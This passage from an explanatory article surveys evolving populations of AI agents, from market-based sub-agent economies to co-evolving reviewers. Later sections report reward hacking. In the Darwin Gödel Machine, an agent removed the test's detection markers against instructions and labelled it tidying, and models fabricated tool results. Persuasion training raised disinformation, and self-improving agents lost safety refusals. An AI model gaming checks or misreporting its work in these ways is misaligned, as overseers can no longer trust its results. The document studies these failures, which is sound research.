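Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they trained it on 100 examples with a planner, an executor and a verifier, each limited to between 64 and 256 tokens of output. For scientific research and company filings, they compared it with GEA, a method in which agents, each with the full set of tools, evolve by sharing experience. For Cloudcast, where the aim is to write a program that sends data between cloud regions cheaply, they mainly compared it with OpenEvolve, which evolves programs with a single coding agent.

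| Task | Economy, mean | Economy, best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent |
| Company filings | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, one agent with all four tools |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | GEA: 1.8% mean, 5.0% best |
| Cloudcast cost (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930, OpenEvolve |

Qi and colleagues' headline result for MATH, a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, comes from their best run. That run puts the team of restricted sub-agents ahead of a single unrestricted agent, which scored 51.9%, but the team's mean is eight points below the single agent's score. The 51.9% is also an officially reported figure, not a result from the same experiment. With another small model, Gemma-2-9B, the team's accuracy rose from 4.2% to 45.1%, against 44.3% for a single agent, and the paper gives no separate mean. The evidence supports a large improvement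 over a weak starting population, but not an advantage over letting one agent write a full answer.

The lead on company filings is small. With twenty test questions, 52.5% is an average of 10.5 correct answers, against nine for the single agent and ten for both GEA and a group of debating agents. Qi and colleagues don't state how many runs they averaged. In scientific research, the best score of 20.0% is four correct answers out of twenty, against one for GEA. Qi and colleagues used test scores to pick that result from several saved versions of the population, which favours lucky versions.

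The results are more convincing where software can calculate the score directly. On Cloudcast, the economy's average cost over three attempts was about 28% below OpenEvolve's. The economy used 30 episodes and OpenEvolve used 300 iterations, but these units aren't equivalent, because the ten episodes that Qi and colleagues describe in detail average about eleven actions each. A group of agents that made the same number of attempts without evolving lowered the cost only to 999. But each of the economy's episodes started from the last working program, so part of its lead may come from building on earlier code rather than from better sub-agents.

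In another task, the system arranged the calculations of an image-recognition network on a specialised chip. The score is energy use multiplied by running time, so lower is better. The economy averaged 39.3 over 24 parts of the network, compared with 43.1 for a single agent on the same language model and 80.2 for DOSA, a specialised method that uses no language model. Most of the improvement over DOSA therefore came with the language model, and the economy lowered the score by about another 9%.

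### Which parts of the economy matter

Removing the auctions lowered scores only slightly, but Qi and colleagues found larger drops when they removed either source of new sub-agents. On company filings, the mean score fell from 52.5% to 33.5% without mutated copies of rich sub-agents, and to 26.0% without amended versions of failed ones. Both scores are below the 45.0% the population achieved before any training, so evolution with only one source of new sub-agents made it worse. A plausible reason is that copying only the richest sub-agents fills the population with one kind of specialist, while other necessary kinds go bankrupt and never return.

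The sizes of the rent and rewards seem to matter less than the order of training. On MATH, multiplying the rent by ten lowered the mean score from 43.9% to 41.8%, cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0%, and quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9%. These differences of two to five points could easily be noise. A population that trained on easy problems first finished at about 57%, compared with about 47% for one that started with the hardest.

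To test whether one sub-agent with every tool would take over, a generalist was added to the filings economy. Its lineage expanded briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to a single member, while the filings and web-search specialists grew to between five and eight members each. The paper attributes this to differences in their prompts. The specialists' instructions became more precise about mistakes with one tool, while the generalist's accumulated broad cautions on topics ranging from fiscal periods to arithmetic.

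The test favored specialists. The generalist ran on the same model as the other agents, and its prompt allowed only one tool call per turn, so having four tools gave it no advantage within a turn. A generalist that ran on a stronger model, or that could complete several steps after winning one auction, might fare differently.

In the scientific-research runs, descendants of one executor, the role that carries out the next step of a derivation, took part in nine of the eleven successful episodes. The founder's prompt had four general instructions, and by the fifth generation the prompt had eight, including one to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns and another to substitute the result back into the original equations. Qi and colleagues think these checks reduced the need for separate verifiers. In episode 11, verifiers acted three times in a ten-step solution. In episode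 33, the population still contained verifiers, but none offered to act, and a three-step solution received full marks.

If that explanation is right, a population can stop using an independent check without anyone deciding to drop it. But the trend is weak. The earliest success, in episode 8, also took three steps and used no verifier, while episode 36 took ten steps and used verifiers twice.

None of Qi and colleagues' experiments measured safety, such as whether evolved prompts mislead the grader, ignore restrictions or hide mistakes. They prove that "malicious" sub-agents eventually go bankrupt, but they define a malicious sub-agent only as one that bids more than it can expect to receive. A sub-agent that profited by fooling the grader would not be malicious by this definition, and the economy would make copies of it.

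### Blind and directed variation

Selection can only act on the variants it is given. In the basic Hayek machine, a mutation replaces a piece of code without regard to what was wrong with it, and most such changes do nothing useful. Baum and Durdanovic tried to improve on this by letting the economy learn how to make variants. They added creation agents, which never bid and get their income from the sub-agents they produce.

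A creation agent can write a new program from scratch or modify an existing one. To modify one, it picks a random member of the population, looks for a particular pattern in its code, and makes a new sub-agent with that pattern replaced. Every sub-agent pays its creators a tenth of its profit plus a small constant. If the sub-agent is a modified program, the creation agent and the holders of "intellectual property" in the original split this payment equally. Creation agents that make profitable sub-agents can afford to make more. The system removes a creation agent when it and its surviving descendants have lost money overall.

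To find out whether creation agents had learned anything, Baum and Durdanovic ran a control in which these agents ran as usual, but the system discarded what they made and used a random mutation instead. After a week, the version with working creation agents performed 30% to 50% better. Some of them had evolved recognisable methods, such as altering sequences of moves to produce good stackers, while the experimenters could not understand others. But matching patterns took so much computing time that the whole system did no better than the simpler one with ordinary mutation. The Rubik's Cube runs also used creation agents and still stalled about halfway. Baum and Durdanovic called the result mixed and judged the method probably impractical with the techniques they had.

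A language model can do a similar job without having to evolve the skill. In the Cloudcast runs, one sub-agent, which requested official evaluations of the program, kept using its limited evaluations on changes that made no difference to the score. The model wrote a successor with an instruction to run quick checks first and request an evaluation only if they suggested a real improvement. Later mutations gave similar habits to the sub-agents that build the program and submit it. A random edit to a prompt would almost never produce an instruction that fits the failure so closely. The model's edit is an example of directed variation, in which the process that makes a variant uses information about what would be better.

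The drop to 26.0% without amended versions suggests that directed repair matters a great deal, but doesn't prove it, because that ablation removed both the information about failures and an entire source of new sub-agents. A cleaner test would rewrite the failed prompts without telling the model how they failed, but the published ablations don't include one.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how much faster guided change can be. In the model, the world is in one of two states in each generation. Individuals choose between two actions, one suited to each state, and those that choose wrongly leave no offspring. A lineage that always took the same action would die out the first time the other state occurred. A lineage does best when its members split between the actions in proportion to how likely each state is.

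Now suppose the probability of the first state changes from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the right 60:40 split, and everyone else is still at 40:60. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt:

- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes, and the population must wait for the rare lineage to take over.
- In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned, which closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation.
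- In agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate variants of themselves before learning. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator picks the best.

The measure of progress is how far the population's growth falls short of what the best possible behaviour would achieve. Reducing this shortfall to 1% of its starting value takes about 145 generations in the Darwinian case, 22 in the Lamarckian case and 6.2 in the agent-directed case with one variant per generation. Using ten variants per generation lowers the agent-directed figure only to 3.9.

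Selection alone is slow mostly because the right behaviour starts out rare. By their formula for rare lineages, growing from one in 10,000 takes about 110 of the 145 generations. Learning avoids this wait because the majority can improve without being replaced. But weak learning, which closes less than about 8% of the gap per generation, can slow adaptation in the long run. It makes the majority so similar to the better lineage that selection has little left to act on, and the last part of the gap closes more slowly than it would under selection alone.

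The comparison is biased towards directed variation in two ways. Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves towards the evaluator's target, whereas a language model can misdiagnose a failure and make a prompt worse. Their Darwinian population also has no mutation, so it models selection among fixed types, not the blind mutation used in the Hayek machine. The figures of 145 and 6.2 therefore don't measure what a language model adds to an evolving population. The same search would also move just as quickly towards a wrong target.

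Directed variation also changes what an observer can conclude from the Price equation. Blind mutations are mostly neutral or harmful, so when a population improves, selection must have caused the improvement. When a language model writes the variants, offspring can be better than their parents on average, and this improvement appears in the transmission term. The uncertain rise in accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition may be an example. The model's tendencies also affect the transmission term. If it tends to add a certain phrase or shortcut whenever it rewrites a prompt, that addition can appear in every lineage at once, even those with no recent common ancestor.

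## Arms races, cycles and parasites

In the Price equation example, sub-agents with the trait left 1.5 descendants in every generation, whatever the rest of the population did. Sub-agents that trade or compete rarely have a fixed advantage like this. A page reader earns nothing if no other sub-agent finds a filing for it to read, and earns less as more page readers appear. Such sub-agents co-evolve, and a trait that helps in one generation can be a handicap in the next.

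### Rock-paper-scissors

The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978, describes selection of this kind:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, fᵢ is its fitness, and f̄ is the population's average fitness. Fitness here is a growth rate, so it can be negative. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average. Copying is exact, so the equation has no counterpart to the Price equation's transmission term.

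Suppose each sub-agent always plays the same move in rock-paper-scissors against random members of the population, gaining 1 for a win and losing 1 for a defeat. The shares are 0.5 rock, 0.3 paper and 0.2 scissors. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its fitness is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Paper's fitness is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and that of scissors is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Paper's share therefore grows, which gives scissors more opponents they can beat, so the share of scissors grows next.

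In the equation, the shares circle for ever and keep returning to their starting point. Populations with separate generations behave worse. If each sub-agent leaves 1 + f descendants on average, the swings get wider:

| Generation | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 45.0% | 39.0% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 12.8% | 63.2% | 24.0% |
| 8 | 10.6% | 7.5% | 81.9% |
| 11 | 54.2% | 0.6% | 45.2% |
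| 14 | 97.9% | 1.8% | 0.3% |

A population of 100 would have, on average, less than one paper player in generation 11. If paper dies out, rock eliminates scissors and only rock remains. Cycling can therefore destroy the variety it depends on. Average fitness is zero in every row, so monitoring it would not reveal this risk.

Dependence between sub-agents can also steady the population. Suppose a task needs one searcher and one reader, and sub-agents meet in random pairs where each partner earns 1 only if the two differ. If a fraction x of the population are searchers, a searcher earns 1 − x on average and a reader earns x. The rarer type earns more, so the population moves towards an even split. Specialists that need each other therefore tend to stay in the population together, without the cycles that tend to arise among specialists that beat each other.

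### Winning without improving

Suppose a designer keeps one champion and replaces it whenever a challenger beats it. Paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each new champion always beats the one before, but after three replacements the designer is back with rock. A rating based only on wins over the previous champion would rise without limit as the cycle repeated.

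It is just as easy to mistake progress for stagnation, because two sides that improve at the same speed can each go on winning half their games. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen named this situation after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Win rates against current rivals therefore can't show whether a population is improving or stuck.

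A flat score can conceal a great deal, as an experiment with hide-and-seek shows. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders received +1 at each moment when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither team received a reward for touching a box or a ramp.

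Six strategies appeared in turn:

1. The hiders ran away and the seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked the boxes in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers pushed ramps against the shelters and climbed in.
4. Some 10 million games later, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
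5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box, and rode it to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked every box before they built.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The fifth worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't on the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it moved the box as well. In other cases, hiders shielded themselves with boxes and left the play area. The simulator allowed both tricks, which the designers discovered by watching the agents use them.

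The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the last defence, probably because small teams did not have time to lock every box. Someone watching only the reward would have thought the hiders were getting worse. Baker and colleagues also tested the trained agents on five other tasks. On three of them, agents with hide-and-seek experience learned faster and performed better in the end than both untrained agents and agents trained to explore. But although they had built shelters for millions of games, they learned to build one around a cylinder slightly more slowly than untrained agents did, which shows that an arms race can produce skills that don't transfer to other tasks.

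This arms race involved no selection. In the reported runs, all the agents shared one network's weights, which ordinary training adjusted. An arms race requires only that the parties adapt to each other, so one can also occur between sub-agents that learn during their lifetimes.

### Parasites in Tierra

Thomas Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, selected among programs without using a designed score. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the first environments in which self-copying programs shared a memory and competed for processor time. Ray started it with one self-copying program of 80 instructions. Random errors altered the copies, and when the memory filled up, the system removed programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors.

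Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbouring program's copying code instead. Being shorter gave them an advantage because they took less time to copy. But these parasites needed hosts to reproduce, so they suffered when they crowded their hosts out. Hosts that resisted parasites then spread, and later some programs captured the processor time of parasites that tried to use them.

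Parasites evolved in Tierra, although nothing rewarded parasitism itself, because one program could use another's code for free. The same opportunity exists wherever sub-agents share a memory or a library of skills. Charging for use, as the Hayek machine's auctions do, is the obvious remedy, but someone must then define what belongs to whom, which is difficult for a note that many sub-agents read. Testing sub-agents one at a time would not reveal the problem. For example, a Tierra parasite placed alone in memory fails to reproduce.

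### Forgetting, and the AlphaStar league

A learner that trains only against its current opponent can lose the ability to beat earlier ones, because it gains nothing by keeping that ability. The usual remedy is to save frozen copies of past opponents and keep playing them. DeepMind's AlphaStar did this on a large scale with three kinds of agent for each of StarCraft II's three races. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out their roles:

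| Agent | Plays against | Starts afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and every saved agent | Never |
| Main exploiter | Main agents only | Each time the league saves a copy |
| League exploiter | Every saved agent | Sometimes, after the league saves a copy |

Only the main agents were meant to become good players. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) explains that the exploiters targeting them did not try to beat every opponent. An exploiter that beats the main agent with a single trick is useful even if any other opponent would easily defeat it, because the main agent then has to learn a defence. League exploiters similarly looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

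Playing every saved opponent equally often would waste most games on opponents that the main agent already beats. The league therefore chose opponents by win rate, a method that *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) calls prioritised fictitious self-play. In a simple version, the main agent meets each opponent in proportion to its chance of losing to that opponent. If it beats three saved opponents 95%, 60% and 20% of the time, they get 4%, 32% and 64% of the games. The rule also repairs forgetting, because if the main agent forgets how to beat an opponent, it starts losing to that opponent and so meets it more often.

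Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. AlphaStar earned these rankings in games against people, so they measured its progress against opponents outside its training league.

Training a league takes a lot of computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020) tried to reproduce the league with fewer resources and found that fully training the exploiters took more than ten days for a single period. Shorter training produced exploiters too weak to threaten the main agent, and the gap widened as the main agent improved. Against weak exploiters, the main agent can win comfortably without having fixed its weaknesses, even though the league is set up the same way.

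### Overfitting to current rivals

Kumar and colleagues used Core War to study competition between programs written by language models. In this 1984 programming game, small programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and try to crash each other. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including those that hold another warrior's code. At each step, the surviving warriors split a fixed amount of fitness equally. In a two-warrior battle, a warrior that crashes halfway through ends with 0.5 and the survivor with 1.5.

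GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, wrote and altered the warriors. In a first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors, for 1,000 iterations each. They found that 96.3% of the human warriors lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But a single evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 27.9% of them on average, because it had overfitted to the one opponent it trained against.

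In each round, the full method evolves a new warrior against the frozen champions of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran it from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that played no part in the evolution. The share that a champion could defeat or tie with rose over the rounds. It rose even when each new warrior faced only the previous champion, so changing opponents helped even without keeping the older ones.

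A longer memory reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors triplets, in which warrior a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and found 77% fewer when warriors trained against up to ten earlier champions than when they trained against only the latest. But a longer memory also slows adaptation to anything new. The latest champion is the only opponent in round one but one of ten in round ten, so a new threat has less and less influence on what evolves next.

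Because older warriors never change, the experiment produces a single line of champions. Kumar and colleagues name a richer setting, in which the whole population adapts at once, as future work. Their results therefore show that old opponents reduce cycling in a fairly easy case.

### Loss of diversity

Champions from the 96 runs also grew more alike in behaviour, measured by how well each did against every human warrior. This trend was weak and showed up only across many runs. On the fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The champions' source code did not converge. Counting distinct programs would therefore overstate the variety in such a collection, since programs with different code may win and lose against the same opponents.

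Within each round, Kumar and colleagues preserved variety with quality-diversity search, which sorted warriors into a grid by how much memory they touched and how many parallel processes they started. When they put all candidates into one cell, so that only the best survived, performance fell, especially in later rounds. But the grid uses part of the search on warriors that aren't yet any good.

Work on attacks against language models has the same problem. In one common design, an attacker learns to write prompts that get past a model's safeguards, while a defender learns to refuse them. Zong and colleagues describe a method that stops an attack from working once the attacker has found it, so that the attacker does not just repeat a few attacks. Another method replays past failures so that the defender does not forget hard cases. The two remedies conflict because an attacker that moves on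 to new attacks no longer gives the defender practice with old ones.

### When the evaluator evolves too

In the examples so far, an outside rule decides who wins. Work such as scientific papers has no such rule, so developers often use a language model as the judge, and a fixed judge eventually stops being useful. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a system that writes papers for an automated reviewer. When the reviewer never changed, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's test papers, although it agreed with human decisions on real papers only 78.2% of the time. Once it accepted every paper, its decisions no longer distinguished better writers from worse ones.

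Their remedy is to let the reviewer evolve too, under restrictions. The system keeps an archive of workspaces, each containing a writer, a reviewer and an agent that edits the workspace to produce a child. For a fixed period, one frozen reviewer grades every writer while the system tests the other reviewers in the archive on an "anchor", a set of real papers with known accept or reject decisions. At the end of the period, the best of these reviewers replaces the frozen one only if it scores higher on the anchor.

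The system then deletes all the old reviewer's marks. In a run that kept them, outdated marks accumulated until the system stopped replacing reviewers. After a deletion, the old work has to be graded again, so the system can replace reviewers only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. This schedule limits the regrading to about twice the total number of evaluations, whereas regrading after every evaluation would make the amount of regrading grow with the square of that number.

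*The Red Queen hypothesis*, the University of Cambridge's July 2026 announcement of the work, calls it preliminary. The size of the gains depends on the task. In a later version of the paper, a coding agent that evolved alongside a code reviewer passed 23 of 28 unseen programming tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for one that evolved against fixed tests alone. On another set of 166 tasks, the difference was three tasks.

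The gain in paper writing is larger. No human reviewed the papers, but four automated reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of those from the co-evolved writer and 21.8% of those from a writer with a fixed reviewer, at about the same search cost. All four preferred the co-evolved writer, but they disagreed widely about quality. One accepted 1% of the papers from the writer with a fixed reviewer, and another accepted 64%.

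When both sides evolve, writers and reviewers can also adapt to each other so that marks rise without better work. This is a kind of collusion, though neither has to intend it. For example, if reviewers survived because their writers did well, a reviewer that accepted everything would spread. The anchor prevents this form of collusion because reviewers get no credit for the marks they give writers.

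The results for mathematical proofs suggest that some mutual adaptation may still occur. Three automated graders marked solutions to 20 olympiad problems from four proof-writing systems. For each of three systems, all the graders gave full marks to the same number of solutions. For the fourth, the best co-evolved system, the two outside graders gave full marks on 8 and 9 problems, while the grader that had evolved alongside it gave full marks on 12. That grader was also the most accurate of those compared on human-marked proofs, so it may have recognised good proofs that the others missed. Human marking of these solutions would help settle the question.

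Iacob and colleagues did find and correct a related bias. A reviewer that evolved while a fixed one did the grading accepted papers written by AI 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as papers written by people. They therefore collected the AI papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score became

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

where p₊ is its accuracy on human papers that deserved acceptance, p₋ its accuracy on those that deserved rejection, and r the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of AI papers.

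The new reviewer was less accurate, matching human decisions on 80% of unseen papers, compared with 88% for the biased one. The formula also rewards rejecting every collected AI paper, including any that deserved acceptance. Equal acceptance rates would be fair only if the two groups of papers were equally good, which nobody has established.

The anchor remains a limitation. Iacob and colleagues warn that reviewers can drift over time if the anchor is weak or biased, while a good anchor keeps them accurate but ties them to the judgements it already contains. Someone also has to supply those judgements. The anchor for papers uses past accept or reject decisions, which Iacob and colleagues call imperfect.

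## When selection rewards the wrong thing

Past decisions on papers are a proxy for the quality of papers, and any such proxy differs in some cases from what people want. For example, the filings grader rewarded any confident answer with a citation, so sub-agent E could skip checking the fiscal period and outbid C. Selection can spread behavior that exploits such a gap through the whole population.

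Suppose C's lineage supplies all the specialists that give final answers. A language model shortens one of their prompts and drops the instruction to check the fiscal period. The result is E, which makes up 1% of these specialists. E earns more per task, so the system copies it more often. If E's kind leaves three descendants for every two C's kind leaves, it makes up more than half of these specialists after twelve generations.

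No sub-agent has to intend any of this. E's prompt only lacks an instruction, and doesn't tell E to mislead the grader. In the Price equation, a missing instruction counts as a trait like any other. Likewise, programs in the Hayek machine could profit from the bugs that created money without understanding them.

### Early cases from digital evolution

For decades, researchers who evolve programs have seen selection reward the wrong thing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs subverted their intentions or exposed bugs in their code. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and rewarded them for speed over the ground. Some became tall and rigid and fell over, which counted as fast movement. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

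GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, was once used to repair a sorting program. The test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and the evolved program passed by returning an empty list, which has no numbers to be out of order. In another experiment, the test compared each candidate program's output with files that held the correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then received full marks.

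Charles Ofria wanted to stop programs in Avida, a world of self-copying programs similar to Tierra, from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in isolation and deleted those that copied faster than their parents, but copying speeds rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each lineage and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

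Researchers remembered these anecdotes because they were surprising, so they don't show how often evolution exploits a score. But Ofria's case shows that selection can work against a test, even in programs far too simple to know that anyone is testing them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A recent case involves agents that run on language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, a frozen language model and a small code base with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent agent from an archive. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.

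The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. Agents that score well and have few working children are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance of reproducing. Children inherit code from their parents. The agents don't compete for turns or work together on a task.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained more precise editing tools and had begun making several attempts and choosing the best. Progress was slower when the original agent made all the modifications, or when the system kept only the latest version instead of an archive.

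The gains also carried over to tests not used in the evolution. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. With a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. These results make it unlikely that the improvement came mainly from tricks specific to one benchmark.

The same process went wrong on a different goal. When its input was very long, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations to reduce this behaviour. The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever it used a tool, so markers in text written by the model showed that it was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn one point for avoiding such imitation and another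 for using tools in every call to the model, averaged over three tasks.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 after its lineage had improved the records and tried deleting invented results. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers the test relied on, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the test could no longer detect them. A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a structured format, which a reviewer could easily mistake for routine tidying.

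Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, because agents exploited the test more often when they could see it. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the agents could still edit the records that the test relied on. The account of the run ends with agent 114 and doesn't follow its descendants, so it shows that a modified agent can exploit a gap in the test and score higher for it, but not that the trick spread.

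### Faster search towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao prove a general result about search with a flawed evaluator. In their two-action example, the best share for the first action is now 60%, but most of the population is still at 40%. The evaluator has the wrong target, which could be 70%. Search and learning both move behaviour towards that target, while survival still depends on the real world. Lo and Zhao's theorem has three parts:

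- The lineage approaches the evaluator's target as quickly as it would approach a correct one, and generating more variants speeds it up.
- Its true loss of growth does not disappear. It settles at the loss that the wrong target causes.
- The population as a whole still recovers in the end, because a lineage that already behaves correctly outgrows the rest.

The loss in the second part is

R(f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

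where p is the true probability of the first state, here 60%, and f is the share of the lineage that chooses the first action. It is zero only when f equals p. At the starting point of 40%, the loss is 0.081 per generation, and at the target of 70% it is 0.023. The next table follows the lineage's average behaviour with one new variant per generation, using the same speeds of search and learning as in the earlier comparison.

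| Generation | Choosing the first action | Distance from evaluator's target | True loss compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30 points | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 20 points | 26% |
| 3 | 61% | 9 points | under 1% |
| 5 | 66% | 4 points | 9% |
| 10 | 69% | 1 point | 25% |

The lineage improves in every row by the evaluator's measure, but its actual behaviour is almost perfect in the third generation and then gets worse. With ten variants per generation, it passes the best behaviour a generation earlier. The theorem doesn't require this overshoot. It happens here because the correct behaviour lies between the starting point and the evaluator's wrong target. If the evaluator's target were 50%, the lineage would improve and then stop short of the correct behaviour.

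Language-model training shows the same pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a model's proxy score keeps rising under heavy optimisation while its actual quality levels off and then declines. It cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that this gap grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. The paper calls this "a structural guarantee", but measured curves cannot show that it must always happen.

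The recovery in the third part of the theorem can be slow. If one individual in 10,000 starts with the correct behaviour, its lineage takes about 400 generations to become common when the evaluator's target is 70%. At a target of 65%, it takes about 1,700, because a smaller error gives the correct lineage a smaller advantage.

Recovery also requires that some lineage already behaves correctly and doesn't follow the evaluator, and that reproduction depends on real outcomes. Many AI systems don't meet these conditions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the score that guides improvement also guides the choice of parents, so a flawed score would misdirect both. The model also treats the error as a wrong number on a single scale, so it doesn't cover an agent that discovers a loophole nobody had thought of, as agent 114 did.

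### Competing for an audience

A market can produce the flawed score without anyone designing it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences with sales pitches, campaign statements, and social media posts. For each product, political candidate, or news story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

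El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. These are the results for the second method. The gain is the share of contests won against the untrained model, minus 50%.

| Task and harmful behaviour | Model | Gain | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
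| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The harmful share rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both methods and five kinds of harmful content. One product description didn't name a material, but the trained model's pitch for it included a claim about soft silicone. The gain in sales also appeared with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 choices.

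The headline percentages make the effect look larger and more consistent than it is. The first training method raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation by 57%, but that was an increase from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, and the model gained almost no sales. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the larger gain in sales raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

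El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation rose again, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. The effect therefore depends on what the audience rewards. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also finds that training for persuasion alone can produce misaligned behaviour, and that safeguards can reduce it.

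In El and Zou's experiment, the competition was between messages. No agent died or left descendants, and the model learned the winning style through ordinary training. The results show that an audience's approval can reward false claims, which is the first step towards selecting for them, but they don't show how a population of competing sellers would evolve over many generations.

### Safety lost during self-improvement

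In El and Zou's tasks, the harmful behaviour could help to win, but safety can also decline when an agent practises on harmless work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve themselves by retraining their model, storing memories, building tools or rearranging their workflow. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that has unintended and undesirable results.

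In one test, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and stored the strategies it learned. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before the tasks, but only 54.4% with the stored strategies in its prompt. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of what the agent learned from the effect of having more text about coding in its prompt.

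Another test shows how a single reward can change behaviour. A simulated customer-service agent stored its past actions with the ratings it received. Its behaviour was stable for about fifty rounds, but then it granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The agent had followed its feedback correctly, but customers' ratings didn't reflect the company's interests.

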